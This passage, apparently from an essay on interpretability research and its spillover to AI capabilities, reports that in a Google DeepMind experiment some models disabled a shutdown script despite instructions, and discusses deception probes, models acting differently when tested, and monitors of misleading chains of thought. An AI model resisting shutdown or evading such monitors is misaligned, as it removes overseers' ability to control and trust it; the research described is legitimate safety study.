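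One of Potts's reasons is that he thinks visible improvements would persuade more of his best colleagues to join the field, since many AI researchers are sceptical of interpretability. He also thinks interpretability has not yet done much for safety, where most gains seem to have come from testing behaviour, adjusting training and designing software well. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to expose its weaknesses. He would still invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

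Potts's advice differs from the 2023 rules, but both sides think that interpretability has done little for safety so far and could matter a lot later. They mainly disagree about whether making models more capable is good or bad. Potts treats it as a success for the field, while Soares and Bushnaq fear that capabilities will advance before anyone can control the results. Evidence about spillover can't settle that disagreement, because a researcher could accept every case in the record and still follow either side's advice.

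The effect of recruiting someone to interpretability also depends on what they would otherwise have worked on. A participant in the 2023 discussion, who taught at a university, expected academic colleagues to choose interpretability projects that were also useful for capabilities. The participant still considered this an improvement, because those colleagues were otherwise publishing ordinary capabilities research. Even an interpretability project with high spillover may advance capabilities less than a year spent making models more efficient. But if a safety researcher moves to the same project, capabilities advance more than they would have otherwise.

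### Google DeepMind's practical turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published guidance on choosing projects in late 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well, and working backwards to a proxy task that researchers can test on today's models. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they recognize that they are being tested, the proxy task could be to suppress that recognition in a current model.

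The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one experiment, models solving mathematics problems learned that they would be shut down after requesting the next problem. Some disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's chain of thought and suspected that the model was confused about which instruction had priority. When the prompt stated that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so the team didn't need its fallback plan of using more elaborate methods on the model's internals. A study like this has very little spillover, because it mainly produces an explanation of one behaviour and a clearer prompt.

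In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how the team narrows down its options. It starts with everything that might help advanced AI go well, then keeps only work that seems essential, suits interpretability researchers and can be tested on current models. None of these filters concerns spillover, but keeping only what seems essential probably reduces it by removing general studies with no clear use for safety.

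Other parts of the approach could increase spillover. The team holds projects on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard because their results may not carry over to frontier models. But these projects may also be among the least likely to improve capabilities. In 2023 Nanda said he would be surprised if his research on grokking, which used a toy model, were directly useful for capabilities. The team also encourages work on reasoning models, and some of its proxy tasks measure capability directly. For example, the project that combined a base model with a reasoning model measured how much of the reasoning model's performance the combination could recover.

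In its companion post on promising research areas, the Google DeepMind team goes further and encourages work that people outside interpretability use in production, because real users provide honest feedback on whether a method works. The team prefers work that makes models safer, but says "this isn't required". Google DeepMind has also formed an applied interpretability team, which it describes as using model internals to make models safer in production. A safety method that meets the cost and speed requirements of a production system has already overcome many of the obstacles to commercial use.

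Some people doubt that the approach will lead to important discoveries. In a discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that planning for impact steers people away from major scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Another agreed, but replied that such curiosity had also driven much of AI progress, and hesitated to encourage more of it even among safety researchers. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the same vision, argues that researchers who judge work by both understanding and measured results end up relying on the results, and keep whatever beats the simple alternatives, whether or not it explains anything.

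If these critics are right, the practical turn lowers the chance of another discovery like induction heads, and so of spillover that changes architectures. It also makes people more likely to reuse particular methods in products. That kind of spillover has been smaller so far, so the turn probably reduces spillover overall, though this wasn't its purpose. Anthropic's interpretability team has since set similar priorities but kept some basic research on how models generalize.

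### A checklist for three invented projects

The rules combine into five questions. Does the project study a general mechanism or a safety property? Could the result lower training loss? Would it suggest an easy edit to a model? Which measurements will the researchers report? How much less would the result help safety if they kept it private? The table applies these questions to three invented projects.

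| Question | Theory of attention outliers | Deception probe | Tool that shortens reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | General mechanism | Safety property | Depends on the description |
| Link to training loss | Yes | No | No, but it lowers running costs |
| Cheap edit | Probably, if the theory is right | No | Yes, a rule for stopping early |
| Measurements reported | Loss and size of outliers | Lies caught and false alarms | Tokens saved, accuracy and misleading reasoning caught |
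| Safety value lost if private | Little | A lot | Some |

The first project would explain why a few activations grow so large and predict which change to the architecture would remove them. A safety researcher should probably choose something else, since four of the five answers suggest high spillover and the last suggests little benefit. It is less clear whether to publish the theory if it already exists. Engineers at several companies study these outliers and publish their results, so keeping the theory private might delay an improvement by only a few months. The checklist omits who else is working on the problem, which matters more in this case than any of its five questions.

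The deception probe is the easiest to judge. It changes nothing in the model, and other developers could use it to monitor their own systems, so the case for publishing is strong. Even with low spillover, the researchers still have to decide how much to publish. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that developers might train their models against public tests for deception, which could leave the models deceptive in ways the tests don't detect. The researchers could publish the probe and keep some of the test scenarios private. The recommended capability measurement wouldn't help here, because a probe that only reads activations doesn't change benchmark scores. The measurement also wouldn't account for the possibility that a company later uses the probe as a training reward.

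The third project is a probe that detects when a reasoning model has settled on an answer. Its developers want to catch models that keep writing as if they were undecided, but an operator could use it to stop them early. Suppose the model writes 1,000 tokens per question and the probe saves 300 of them with almost no loss of accuracy. If a fixed limit on reasoning would save 250 at the same accuracy, the probe contributes only the other 50. Suppose also that the probe catches 80 of 100 misleading chains of thought, while a monitor that reads only the text catches 30.

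The checklist gives no clear answer here. The same probe targets a safety property if the paper is about monitoring and performance if the paper is about cost. The question about training loss does not cover the savings at all. Even with every measurement, the researchers would have to decide whether catching 50 more misleading chains of thought is worth cutting the cost of reasoning by about 5% for everyone. That depends on whether developers would use the monitor and how much harm slightly cheaper reasoning does.

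Researchers might avoid part of the problem by building a detector that needs the finished text. It could still show where the model settled on its answer, but it couldn't stop the model from writing the rest. Someone could use the detector's results to train a probe that works earlier, but this would take more effort than adding a stopping rule to a probe that already works while the model is writing.
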